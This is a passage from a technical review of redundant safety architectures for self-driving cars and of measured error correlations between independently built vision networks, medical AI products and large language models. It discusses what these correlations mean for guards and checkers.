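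All three nuclear layers use conventional software. In the version for cars, a learned primary system drives, a learned safety system with different perception can overrule it, and a conventional emergency backup brakes if both fail to deal with a danger. Suppose the primary system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The safety system might detect an unclassified obstruction and change lanes as a precaution. If it doesn't, the backup detects the obstruction as the car gets close and brakes hard.

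An example shows how much diversity this arrangement requires. Suppose the primary makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours, and the backup fails to handle one in 10,000 of those mistakes. Even if the safety system did nothing, an accident would occur once in 10 million hours.

| Share of the primary's mistakes that the safety system corrects | Emergency braking | Accident rate the safety case can claim |
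|---|---|---|
| none | every 1,000 hours | 1 in 10 million hours |
| 50% | every 2,000 hours | 1 in 10 million hours |
| 90% | every 10,000 hours | 1 in 10 million hours |

The main strength of the ladder is that its claim about accidents still holds if the safety system corrects only 50% of the mistakes instead of the expected 90%, although passengers will experience five times as many emergency stops. The claim holds only if the safety system creates no new dangers and the backup's failure rate applies to the situations that the primary gets wrong, which may be harder than the average obstacle on a test track.

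If engineers design the layers separately, a manoeuvre that the primary has correctly judged safe may still trigger the backup. The primary then has to allow for the backup's reactions and sometimes choose a worse manoeuvre. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to develop all the layers as a whole while preserving the diversity between them, and they call this challenging.

### The guard needs perception too

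To choose a safe action, a system such as a self-driving car needs what Bloomfield and Rushby call a *local model*, which records what is around the car and where, and a *domain model*, which describes how those things move. Engineers can write the domain model by hand, since braking distances follow from physics, so they can build a highly assured guard that checks each planned action against the local model. But if a learned perception system builds the local model and misses a pedestrian, the guard will approve a path through that pedestrian.

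Some systems avoid the problem. A drone that is safe anywhere inside a permitted block of airspace needs only conventional navigation to establish its position and conventional guidance to turn it back. Designers can also change the task, for example by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own closed track instead of a lane in mixed traffic.

Bloomfield and Rushby are "torn" between two kinds of guard for open traffic. A guard without learned components may be possible to assure, but its interventions are crude. Adding learned perception could let the guard detect dangers earlier and respond more gently, but would make it as hard to assure as the primary system.

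Automatic emergency braking is the obvious candidate for a simple guard. It can work with a basic sensor such as radar and rules derived from vehicle dynamics, and a US regulation requires it on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. However, the American Automobile Association found that existing systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and not at all effective against sideways collisions at intersections. A US government study sorted 5.9 million accidents with human drivers into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. Defenders of simple guards can reply that how an accident came about hardly matters in the last second, because the car can then only brake or swerve.

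Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest using several simple guards, each for a narrow set of conditions that they call a *micro-ODD*. (An ODD, or operational design domain, is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work.) Radar with emergency braking might serve in dense traffic, while on a highway a longer-range camera could slow the car earlier. If all the guards were active at once, their false alarms would add up, so a selector has to activate the one that applies. The selector would probably need machine learning, though for a much simpler task than driving. A wrong choice would switch off the guard that is needed, so the safety proof would again depend partly on a learned component.

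### Guards that use the primary's picture of the road

*The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of occasions when test cars had to stop driving themselves. The analysis attributed 14% of them to faults and 69% to *functional insufficiencies*, which are limits of a function that is working as built. For example, a network may miss a partly hidden pedestrian. The paper compares several designs for a guard that catches such errors while the car is driving. The designs differ mainly in the world model, or picture of the surroundings, that the guard uses.

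| What the guard uses | Perception errors it can catch | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The primary's world model | none | no clear fallback if the guard blocks a plan |
| A separate safety model | those absent from the safety model | false alarms trigger a harsh fallback |
| A separate model, plus a comparison of the two models | the same, some of them earlier | harmless differences can stop the car |
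| A separate model, with the primary restricted to space that both models show as free | the same | developers may entangle the two perception systems |
| Two separate safety models | more than with one | limited fallback |

A guard that relies on the primary's model of its surroundings can catch a bad plan, but it can't detect an object missing from that model. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is such a guard, so it protects only against dangers that perception has already found. In the earlier formula for joint failure, ρ is 1 for perception errors, even if the guard and the primary share no code. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore class this arrangement as unassurable, however thoroughly engineers have verified the guard's software.

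Giving the guard its own perception reduces ρ by an unknown amount. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the guard could have an easier task than the primary system. The primary must distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian to predict where each will go, whereas the guard could put a generous box around every object. They think this should improve safety, but they know of no credible way to prove that the simpler model is more trustworthy.

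### Synergistic Redundancy

A guard can have its own perception and still contain no learned parts if its task is narrow enough. In *Synergistic Redundancy* (2022), Bansal, Yu and colleagues limited the guard to detecting obstacles, without identifying them. In an earlier survey of fatal crashes involving automated driving, they had found a known or suspected failure to detect an obstacle in every case.

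The design has two layers. The mission layer is Apollo 5.0, Baidu's driving software, which relies on neural networks. The safety layer contains only software that engineers can analyse and verify. It groups lidar points into obstacles by geometry and checks whether the mission layer has also detected each one. If the mission layer has missed an obstacle that the car could hit, the safety layer brakes. The geometric method took 7 milliseconds on average, compared with 69 for the corresponding step in Apollo.

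The method comes with a guarantee that engineers can use in calculations. With the simulated lidar, it always detects an obstacle of height h at a distance of x metres if

h ≥ 0.037x − 0.034

For the back of a saloon car, which is 0.75 metres high, this gives a guaranteed range of (0.75 + 0.034)/0.037, or about 21.2 metres. The car must be able to stop within that distance. If it brakes at a metres per second squared, reacts after L seconds and has D metres in which to stop, its highest safe speed is

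v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

With a = 7.5, L = 0.01 and a safety margin of 10 centimetres, v is 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 kilometres per hour. For an object 30 centimetres high, the same formulas give about 41 kilometres per hour.

Bansal and colleagues tested the design in a simulator with a stationary vehicle in the car's path. They combined eight starting speeds with ten distances and ran each combination ten times. In one series, they injected faults that made the mission layer appear to miss the obstacle. Up to the calculated speed limit, the car did as well as one that braked fully from the first moment. Above that limit, the car often still stopped in time, but the design did not guarantee it.

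This is good evidence that a guard without learned parts can cover one hazard in traffic, and that its guarantee does not depend on how the primary fails. The guarantee also holds after the primary is retrained, because retraining may change the errors that reach the guard but not the geometry. However, its conditions are strict. The obstacle must be wider than the gap between two laser beams, extra sensors must cover the area closest to the car, and each beam must return from the first solid thing in its path. Fog breaks the last condition, and Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb reduces the speed limit to about a third in haze and a tenth in dense fog. For the simulated car, a tenth is 1.8 metres per second, a brisk walking pace.

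The guard also does nothing about mistakes other than missed obstacles. If Apollo detects a deer and then steers badly, the safety layer does not intervene, because it cannot judge whether hitting the deer is better than hitting another vehicle. The Uber software had detected Elaine Herzberg before it lost track of her path, so a check for missed obstacles might not have been enough.

### A comparison of four architectures

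Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, modelled four designs for a car that drives itself on motorways without human supervision. Two members of the team work for the supplier TTTech Auto. The first design takes a majority vote among three complete driving channels. The second is Kopetz's scheme of a primary, a monitor and a fallback. The third has two layers, each with its own driving system and checker. The fourth, AD-EYE, has a driving channel and a second channel that sets limits on it and can take over.

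In the model, every complex component, such as a driving channel or a monitor, fails once in 100,000 hours on average. Simple components, such as voters, fail once in a million hours. A failed complex component either stops producing output or gives dangerous commands. When no channel can give a usable command, the car carries out a stored emergency stop, which succeeds in 75% to 95% of cases. Drago and colleagues varied the share of complex-component failures that came from a common cause between 5% and 20%, but never set it to zero, so the study has no case in which these failures are fully independent.

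With a common-cause share of 12.5%, the two-layer design was the safest over the first 35,000 hours, and Kopetz's scheme was almost as safe. The voting design kept the car running longest if healthy channels rarely disagreed. If they disagreed once in 10,000 hours, it was the least safe design, because each disagreement triggers the stored stop, which fails 15% of the time in this setting. Disagreements alone would then cause 1.5 dangerous events per 100,000 hours, which is higher than the failure rate of a single complex component.

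Over unlimited time, AD-EYE was the most likely to end in a safe stop, followed by Kopetz's scheme. Both tend to stop the car at an early failure. The voting and layered designs keep the car driving after parts fail, which gives further failures time to accumulate.

Raising the common-cause share from 5% to 20% did not change the ranking of the designs by mean time to failure, and it hardly changed how often each design ended safely. It did lengthen the time to failure, which can happen because more sharing means fewer separate failures, although a shared failure disables more of the system. If λ is the failure rate of one component and s is the common-cause share, three components fail separately at a rate of 3λ(1−s) and together at a rate of λs. With λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour, the average time to the first failure of either kind rises from about 34,500 hours at s = 5% to about 38,500 hours at s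 = 20%.

These results are useful for comparing ways of reacting to a failure, but they are weak evidence about learned channels. In the model, failures arrive at a constant rate, whereas a blind spot causes a failure each time a certain kind of scene appears. Monitors also have the same failure rate as the systems they monitor. The argument for a conventional guard is that a simple guard can be far more reliable than the primary, and the model does not represent that difference. Drago and colleagues state that they have not checked the model against real systems.

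### When stopping is dangerous

The ladder assumes that the last layer can bring the car to a safe state. In a reactor that state is shutdown, but a car has no equivalent that is safe everywhere. In *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out that stopping in the left lane of a highway or in a tunnel can be highly risky. They want the guard to have a choice of manoeuvres, such as pulling over to the side of the road, and to behave predictably enough for engineers to assure those manoeuvres. To pull over, a guard must detect the lane markings, the traffic behind and the space at the roadside, so it needs better perception than one that can only brake.

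Even a guard that detects a danger may be unable to end it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a monitor that predicts when a car will no longer be able to complete its trip and then hands control to a fallback. In scenarios with random faults, the fallback had taken over in all 30 unsuccessful runs, but 24 of them still ended in a safety failure. Dense traffic left the fallback too little room to recover.

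False alarms add to the danger, because an unnecessary hard stop can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose a car gets into real danger once in 10,000 hours and its guard raises a false alarm once in 1,000 hours. Ten out of every 11 interventions are then unnecessary. Making the guard less sensitive would reduce false alarms but let more real dangers through. Adding a learned safety system between the primary system and the guard does not solve this problem, because it can prevent only interventions caused by the primary's mistakes, and the guard could still brake for a radar echo off a metal sign.

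Hanselaar and colleagues propose the Safety Shell, in which several complete driving channels check one another. If one goes wrong, another can continue the journey, which avoids a harsh fallback. In their simulations, the Safety Shell was at least as safe as the alternatives and kept the car driving itself more of the time. Its safety depends on diverse channels not sharing the same error, an assumption that Bloomfield and Rushby want to keep out of the proof.

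Outside vehicles, the value of a conventional guard depends on whether engineers can specify a correct result. If an AI system produces a schedule or a computer program, conventional tools can check the finished product regardless of how the system produced it. Correctness is much harder to specify for a language model that answers customers or carries out research. Bloomfield and Rushby expect that checking such a model will often take more AI, and they ask for checkers that are diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor. Demonstrating that a learned checker is diverse requires measuring how often it fails on the same inputs as the model it checks.

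## How often separately trained vision networks fail on the same inputs

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small vision networks, changing one factor at a time, and counted how often both networks were wrong about the same image. Other researchers have since counted the shared errors of object detectors, large pretrained models and commercial software that analyzes medical scans.

### Letters and everyday images

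The experiments used two public image datasets. From EMNIST, they used 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten letters in 26 classes. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour images of animals and machines in ten classes. The basic network had two convolutional layers, which detect small patterns in an image, and a final layer that classified the image.

Gottschalk and colleagues varied three factors independently for each pair of networks. The two networks learned either from the same images or from two sets with no image in common. They either had the same architecture or differed in that one had a third convolutional layer. Their random starting weights came from either one type of distribution or two. The team trained each of the eight combinations ten times on each collection.

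Only the training data clearly affected how strongly the networks' failures were correlated. On letters, the failure correlation ρ was 0.71 when the networks shared their training data and 0.57 to 0.58 when they did not. On CIFAR-10, ρ was 0.73 to 0.74 with shared data and 0.65 to 0.66 without. Changing the architecture or the starting weights moved ρ by no more than 0.01. In every case, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the networks failed independently.

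In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the failures of networks trained on separate data are still correlated because some images are hard for nearly every network of this kind.

The networks trained on separate data had less correlated failures but were also less accurate, so they did not fail together less often. The last two columns below come from applying the formula p² + ρp(1−p) to the average published figures.

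| Images | Training data | One network fails | ρ | Both fail | Both fail if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | shared | 8.9% | 0.71 | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| Letters | separate | 10.3% | 0.58 | 6.4% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | shared | 27.8% | 0.74 | 23% | 7.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | separate | 33.8% | 0.65 | 26% | 11% |

On letters the two effects cancelled out, and on CIFAR-10 separate data made the pair worse. The gap in accuracy is hard to explain, because a network's own accuracy cannot depend on its partner's training data, and Gottschalk and colleagues write that they trained every network on half the data to keep the comparison fair. Something else may have differed between the two conditions, possibly the amount of data, and that difference could account for part of the drop in correlation.

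The finding about architecture is also limited because it tested only a small change, one extra layer. Li and colleagues compared models that differed more. They trained logistic regression, two decision-tree methods, two plain neural networks and two convolutional networks on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested them on 500. The errors of the two convolutional networks were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly with those of the other models. However, they did not try to make the models accurate, and adding a very different model may help little if it is often wrong.

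### Confident and doubtful answers

If varying difficulty is the only reason that networks fail together, their failures should be independent among images of equal difficulty. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated each test image's difficulty from the two networks' uncertainty, which they measured as the entropy of the probabilities each network gave to the classes. Entropy is low when nearly all of the probability falls on one class. They added the two entropies for each image and sorted the images by this sum into eight groups of equal size.

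The failures were still correlated within every group, most strongly where the networks were most confident. For letters with shared data, ρ was about 0.45 in the least confident group and between 0.99 and 1.0 in the five most confident groups. With separate data, it ranged from about 0.27 to 1.0. The pattern was similar for CIFAR-10.

The overlap in failures on confidently classified images follows partly from how the images were grouped. Two networks are rarely both confident of different answers, so the confident groups consist mostly of images on which they agree, and if they agree on a wrong answer, both have failed. Some of these images may also be mislabeled, which would make every good network appear to fail on them. The overlap is still a problem for a safety architecture, because neither a comparator nor a check for low confidence is likely to catch a wrong answer that both networks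 give confidently.

### Training networks to disagree

Developers can also try to reduce the correlation directly. Gottschalk and colleagues trained two networks, A and B, together and added a penalty to the usual measure of error:

J = −average over the training images of [ W_A × log(1 − P_B(A's answer)) + W_B × log(1 − P_A(B's answer)) ]

W_A is 1 when A is wrong and 0 when it is right, and P_B(A's answer) is the probability that B gives to the answer A chose. Suppose A misreads an "l" as an "i". The image adds 2.3 to the sum if B gives "i" a probability of 0.9, but only 0.1 if B gives it a probability of 0.1. A weight λ determines how much the penalty counts.

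An ordinary pair of networks, combined by adding their probabilities, classified about 93.5% of letters correctly. A moderate penalty (λ = 7.5) lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's accuracy by almost one percentage point, although each network became a little less accurate.

A strong penalty did harm because it lowered accuracy. At λ = 200, average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%, and the correlation, though below 0.3, was still too high to pass a test for independence. Even with no correlation, two networks that each fail on 28% of letters would fail together on 0.28², or 7.8%, which is more than the 6.5% for an ordinary pair.

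On letters, the penalty reduced the correlation mainly for doubtful images. With λ = 7.5, the correlation fell from 0.44 to 0.07 in the most doubtful group but stayed at 0.99 or above in the three most confident groups. On CIFAR-10, the correlation fell in every group. The largest drop was in the third most confident group, from 0.94 to 0.63, while the correlation in the most confident group was still 0.89.

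Gottschalk and colleagues then trained five networks on letters in the same way and averaged the results over 30 runs.

| Five networks on letters | Average ρ | At least one right | At least three right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately | 0.67 | 96% | 92% |
| Penalty, λ = 10 | 0.53 | 97% | 90% |
| Penalty, λ = 100 | 0.43 | 93% | 64% |

If five networks with 91% accuracy failed independently, all five would be wrong on only six letters in a million, and at least three would be right on 99.4%. The published theoretical figure for three, 96%, does not follow from the accuracy given for it. In the experiment, all five ordinary networks were wrong on the same 4% of letters. A penalty of λ = 10 reduced this to 3% but also made the majority right less often. At λ = 100, the accuracy of the individual networks ranged from 39% to 91%.

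Another penalty, aimed at the correlation itself, made the correlation negative but improved the group even less.

### Five views of a digit

Gottschalk and colleagues roughly imitated different sensors using 3D-MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits represented as clouds of points in space. They rotated each digit by five fixed angles, all multiples of 20 degrees, and flattened each result into a picture. They then trained five networks, each on pictures from only one angle.

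Without any penalty, the average correlation between the failures of the five digit networks was 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five networks that read the same picture of a letter. The individual networks got 70% to 82% of digits right, and all five together got 89%, a gain of seven percentage points over the best network. Combining five networks on letters gained only about one percentage point.

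The failures were still not independent. All five networks misclassified the same 3% of digits, and at least three were right on 82%. If the failures had been independent, these figures would have been 0.1% and 90%. Penalizing shared errors did not help here. At λ = 100, the penalty lowered the average correlation to 0.15, but the group's accuracy fell from 89% to 79%.

The experiment has no control group of five networks that all see these digits from the same angle, so it is uncertain how much the different angles contribute to the low correlation. Low accuracy alone does not explain it, since the CIFAR-10 networks made more errors and had correlations of at least 0.65. The angles probably matter, because flattening a digit from different sides hides different strokes.

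### From small networks to roads

One counterexample is enough to refute the assumption that separately trained networks fail independently, and these experiments provide many. Small networks also take little compute to train, so the researchers could repeat each combination and be fairly sure that a difference of 0.13 in correlation was not due to chance.

The experiments do not establish a value of ρ for a car, because their networks failed on 9% to 34% of images, while a safety channel may be allowed one failure in 10,000. If ρ stayed at 0.58 at that level, a second network would reduce failures by a factor of 1.7. But ρ could rise or fall as networks improve. It would rise if better training removed the errors peculiar to one network and left ambiguous images on which every network fails, and it would fall if training removed the shared errors instead.

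The task also differs from a car's, because each test image contains one object in the middle, whereas a car must find an unknown number of objects and gets another chance in the next frame. The five views of a digit come from the same set of points, without fog, glare or sensor noise, and a badly written digit is badly written from every angle. Gottschalk and colleagues call their results preliminary and not directly applicable to cameras, lidar and radar.

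### Object detectors

Nagao and Machida's experiments are closer to driving, although their images come from a simulator. Their measures of coverage and certainty also allow a rough estimate of ρ. One minus coverage is the share of objects that both detectors get wrong, and one minus certainty is the share that at least one gets wrong. The average of these two shares is the average error rate e of the two detectors. If they are about equally good, then

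ρ ≈ (share both get wrong − e²) / (e(1−e))

| Pair | At least one wrong | Both wrong | Approximate ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD | 32% | 7.1% | 0.20 |
| RT-DETR and FCOS | 29% | 8.3% | 0.32 |
| YOLOv8n and SSD | 28% | 15% | 0.64 |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 23% | 15% | 0.72 |
| YOLOv8n with two cameras 30 cm apart | 23% | 16% | 0.75 |

By this estimate, changing the detector can reduce the correlation much more than moving the camera 30 centimetres. Different views helped more with the digits, presumably because a rotation of 20 degrees or more reveals a different shape, while the two cameras see nearly the same scene. But the detectors differ in more than their architecture, since the members of the YOLO family also share a developer. The low values also somewhat overstate the detectors' diversity, because an object that only one detector falsely reports counts as an error the other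 does not share. A detector with many false alarms of its own therefore looks diverse.

The practical gain from combining detectors was small. The best single detector, RetinaNet, had an accuracy score of 0.588. Nagao and Machida combined four detectors, including RetinaNet, and kept the objects that at least half of them reported, which raised the score to 0.609. Adding SSD, the weakest detector, lowered it to 0.559.

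### A core of hard inputs

With more than two models, researchers can see whether errors are spread out or concentrated on certain inputs. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) tests ten architectures on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light for each pixel, and counts how many models misclassify each pixel. The best architecture scored 0.173 higher than the worst on an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1, a gap eleven times the average variation between random seeds.

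The ten models still made many of the same errors. In one run, all ten misclassified the same 1,779 pixels. Of the pixels that at least one model misclassified, 30% were misclassified by seven or more. The number of pixels fell as the number of wrong models increased to six, but rose again at nine and ten. If the errors were independent, it would have kept falling, and pixels that seven or more models got wrong would be rare. Almost all of the pixels that every model misclassified belonged to two classes that are hard to tell apart by their spectra. Another architecture would probably not help with these pixels, because the image lacks the information needed to distinguish the two classes.

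The average pairwise overlap of misclassified pixels was 0.471 across all ten models and 0.537 among the four strongest, which came from four different architecture families. This supports the worry that better networks share more of their remaining errors.

Shared errors can also come from the definition of the task. *RBT4DNN* (2025) describes a test of three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, using artificially generated pictures of animals with specified features. Each classifier passed between 93.7% and 99.5% of the tests for each of four requirements. All three shared 36.3% of the 932 failures, whereas less than 0.5% would be expected if they failed independently. Some of the pictures showed both a moth and a daisy, but the classifiers had to choose one label, as would a fourth classifier with the same list of labels.

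### Large pretrained models

The most extensive recent measurement is of vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 of these models from eight families, where models in a family share architecture, training data and pretraining methods. Across 20,001 questions about photographs, the correlation between a pair of models' scores averaged 0.67 within families and 0.53 between families.

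These correlations mean that the models count as only a few independent voters. By a standard formula, n voters with an average correlation of r are equivalent to n/(1 + (n−1)r) independent ones. The five Qwen2.5 models therefore count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.67), or about 1.4 voters. Bugaud uses a different calculation, based on the whole table of correlations, and gets 2.9 effective voters for all 17 models.

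Voting therefore gained little. The best single model scored 86.3%, and a vote weighted toward the better models scored 86.7%. On another set of questions, the vote scored 64.0% and the best model 64.3%. On the first set, choosing the best of the 17 answers to each question would have scored 95.1%. Different models got different questions right, but the vote did not reliably select the right answer.

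On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right and the majority outvoted it. Bugaud tried to prevent this by giving each model family one vote, weighted by the family's accuracy, which recovered 26% of the score on those questions. But the change lowered the score by 1.5 points on the much larger group of easy questions, because weak families gained influence. By the published figures, the losses slightly outweighed the gains. A trained program that chose among the proposed answers did better, raising the score to about 87.4%.

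The study's model families differ in several ways at once, so the gap between 0.67 and 0.53 does not show which difference matters. The scoring also depends on the answers of ten people. If they disagree about a question, every model is likely to lose marks on it, which raises the correlation even between models with nothing in common.

Other studies give reference points for these numbers. They use *error consistency*, written κ (kappa), which compares how often two classifiers are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

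κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two networks fail equally often, κ equals ρ. According to *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), three runs of the same vision-language model on 300 path-tracing puzzles had an average κ between 0.64 and 0.96, depending on the model. When two runs both failed, they gave the same wrong answer 42% to 74% of the time, even though each answer was a sequence of eight colours. A correlation of 0.67 is therefore within the range for repeated runs of a single model, though the tasks differ.

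Vision networks' errors overlap less with people's than with each other's. *LAION-C* (2025) reports κ values of 0.15 to 0.45 between vision models and human participants on a benchmark of images unlike those in the usual training collections.

### Commercial systems that read the same scans

Hospitals can buy competing products for the same task, so researchers in medical imaging have compared finished systems from separate companies. *Comparative accuracy of two commercial AI algorithms for musculoskeletal trauma detection* (Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues, 2025) tested two fracture detectors on 998 X-ray examinations. The detectors were BoneView, made by Gleamer in Paris, and RBfracture, made by Radiobotics in Copenhagen. Two specialists had found fractures or dislocations in 413 of the examinations.

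A follow-up study, *AI detection of knee joint effusion from radiographs* (Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues, 2026), tested how well the same two products detected fluid in the knee joint, which was present in 69 of 123 X-rays. The number of shared errors can be calculated from the published results for each product and for the two combined.

| Type of error | BoneView | RBfracture | Both | Both if independent | ρ |
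|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed injuries (of 413) | 44 | 53 | 33 | 6 | 0.64 |
| False alarms for injury (of 585) | 67 | 63 | 33 | 7 | 0.45 |
| Missed knee fluid (of 69) | 40 | 17 | 16 | 10 | 0.42 |

The two fracture detectors come from different companies in different countries, yet their misses are about as correlated as those of the small CIFAR-10 networks trained on separate data. A hospital that acted on an alarm from either product would miss 33 injuries instead of the 44 that BoneView misses alone, but false alarms would rise from 67 to 97.

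Some injuries are harder to see, and the specialists had marked each injury as subtle or obvious. BoneView missed 28% of the subtle injuries and RBfracture missed 36%, while each missed 5% of the obvious ones. If the products failed independently within each group, they would share about 11 misses. The difference between subtle and obvious injuries therefore explains only a small part of the 33 shared misses. Other causes could include similar training data, finer differences in difficulty, and mistakes by the specialists, who judged from the same X-rays.

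The knee results show that ρ can understate the overlap in failures when one system misses far more cases than the other. BoneView missed 40 cases and RBfracture missed 17, so ρ could not exceed 0.49, and the observed value was 0.42. BoneView caught only one of the 17 cases that RBfracture missed. Huhtanen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to different settings, since BoneView missed more cases but raised no false alarms.

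Products can also have different weaknesses. *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* (Watanabe, Morisaka and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems on 353 lung growths in 102 patients. Fujifilm's system had particular trouble with growths near the centre of the lung, while Plusman's had trouble with large growths and with patients who had ten or more. These differences are a reason to expect some benefit from using both systems, but they don't show how many growths both missed.

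Pairing a product with a person may give more diversity than pairing it with a second product. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three products for detecting bleeding in the brain on 3,902 scans from a Stockholm hospital, 176 of which showed a haemorrhage. The radiologists who first read the scans (49 people, mostly trainees) missed 24 of these and the best product, Aidoc, missed 17, but only seven were missed by both. The correlation between the radiologists' failures and Aidoc's was about 0.26, and for the other two products it was about 0.30 and 0.42. These values fall within the range that *LAION-C* gives for people and vision models.

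The true correlations are probably somewhat higher. Järlevi and colleagues did not re-examine the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three products had called normal. A scan with a haemorrhage that all five missed would therefore count as normal, although this kind of joint failure matters most.

### Which ingredient has the best evidence

Of the individual ingredients, training data has the best evidence for lowering the correlation ρ. Gottschalk and colleagues varied it separately from the others, and ρ fell modestly on both image collections, but this is not evidence of fewer joint failures. Using a clearly different view of the object had a larger effect and improved the combined result, but the only evidence is one experiment on digits with no control group. Very different detector designs also look promising, though nobody has yet separated the effect of architecture from the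 effects of their other differences.

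## How sharing training data or a base model affects joint errors

Gottschalk and colleagues trained two small vision networks on separate data and counted how often both failed. Large language models cost too much to train for such an experiment, so researchers compare existing ones. Different companies develop these models but train them largely on the same public text, and some models are adapted from the same base model.

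### The same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. They used stored answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's had 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's HELM had 71 models' answers to 14,042.

When two models both answered a HELM question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each HELM question has three wrong options, so models that chose among them at random would match a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

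Comparing models' rate of matching errors with random choice can overstate how dependent their errors are, because some wrong options attract more errors than others. If 70% of the errors on a question go to one wrong option, 20% to another and 10% to the last, two models that err independently match with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, compared with 1/3 if they chose among the wrong options at random. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. Whatever the reason for the match, a comparator cannot detect an error when both models give the same wrong answer.

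The match rate also depends on what the two models have in common.

| Difference between pairs of models | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | about +5 points | about +13.5 points |

On HELM, more accurate models had more similar errors, and accuracy mattered far more than whether the models had the same developer. In a further test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairs. More accurate models again had more similar errors, but having the same developer made no clear difference.

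On HELM, a Llama model that reads images and a related text-only Llama model gave the same wrong answer on 97% of their joint errors, as expected, since developers built one on the other. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 matched on 99.9% of theirs, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. An engineer who paired these two because they came from different companies would have gained almost nothing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence, since vendors use overlapping public text, may start from common base models and test on the same benchmarks.

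### A measure of similarity

The match rate ignores questions that only one model gets wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that uses every question, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It has the same form as error consistency, κ:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that the two models give the same answer, averaged over all questions, if each draws its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. The other term, c_exp, is the agreement expected from two independent models that are equally accurate:

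c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1−a₁)(1−a₂) × average of 1/(k−1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and k is the number of options. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would.

CAPA corrects for accuracy, because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions just by being right. Unlike error consistency, it treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also accounts for confidence, so two models that split probability 49–51 and 51–49 between two options count as similar even though their top answers differ.

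In the earlier example, networks A and B were both right on 930 of 1,000 inputs and gave the same wrong answer on 12. With ten options and no probabilities, c_obs is 0.942, c_exp is about 0.912 and CAPA is 0.34, compared with an error consistency of 0.42. If A and B had never given the same wrong answer, CAPA would still be 0.20, because they are right together more often than chance predicts. A safety case therefore still needs the number of matching wrong answers.

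Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models, the more similar they were. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding, but both teams used the same Hugging Face leaderboard, so the two results are only partly independent.

### Forecasts and estimates

When models give numerical answers, researchers can correlate their errors directly. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlations between pairs of models were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82, and Spiro concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise". Excluding questions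 whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training barely changed the average correlation.

These correlations are weaker evidence of shared error than they seem, because both models' errors are measured against the same outcomes. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about the events and answer about 30% every time, with independent random variation that has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If 30% of the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.21 and each forecaster's answers have a variance of 0.0225. The correlation between their errors is then 0.21/0.2325, or about 0.90, which is higher than for any pair of the real models. A better sign of shared error is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would leave a bias of about 11 points.

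Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested 15 openly available models on 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate 100 times too high has an error of 2. The models' average errors on each question had a mean correlation of 0.827 across the 105 pairs of models. A few questions with extremely large or small answers inflated this figure, and methods less sensitive to them gave 0.64 to 0.67.

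The true value is part of both errors here too, which matters because all 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. When Fortuna and Bertalanič removed that trend, the robust correlations were still 0.60 to 0.69. These correlations are better evidence of shared error than the forecasting ones, though they cover only fairly small models that answered without extended reasoning.

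### Why repeated samples do not help much

Many developers ask one model the same question several times and combine the answers. The estimation study shows what this can achieve. The error of sample k on question j has three parts:

error = μ + c_j + u_jk

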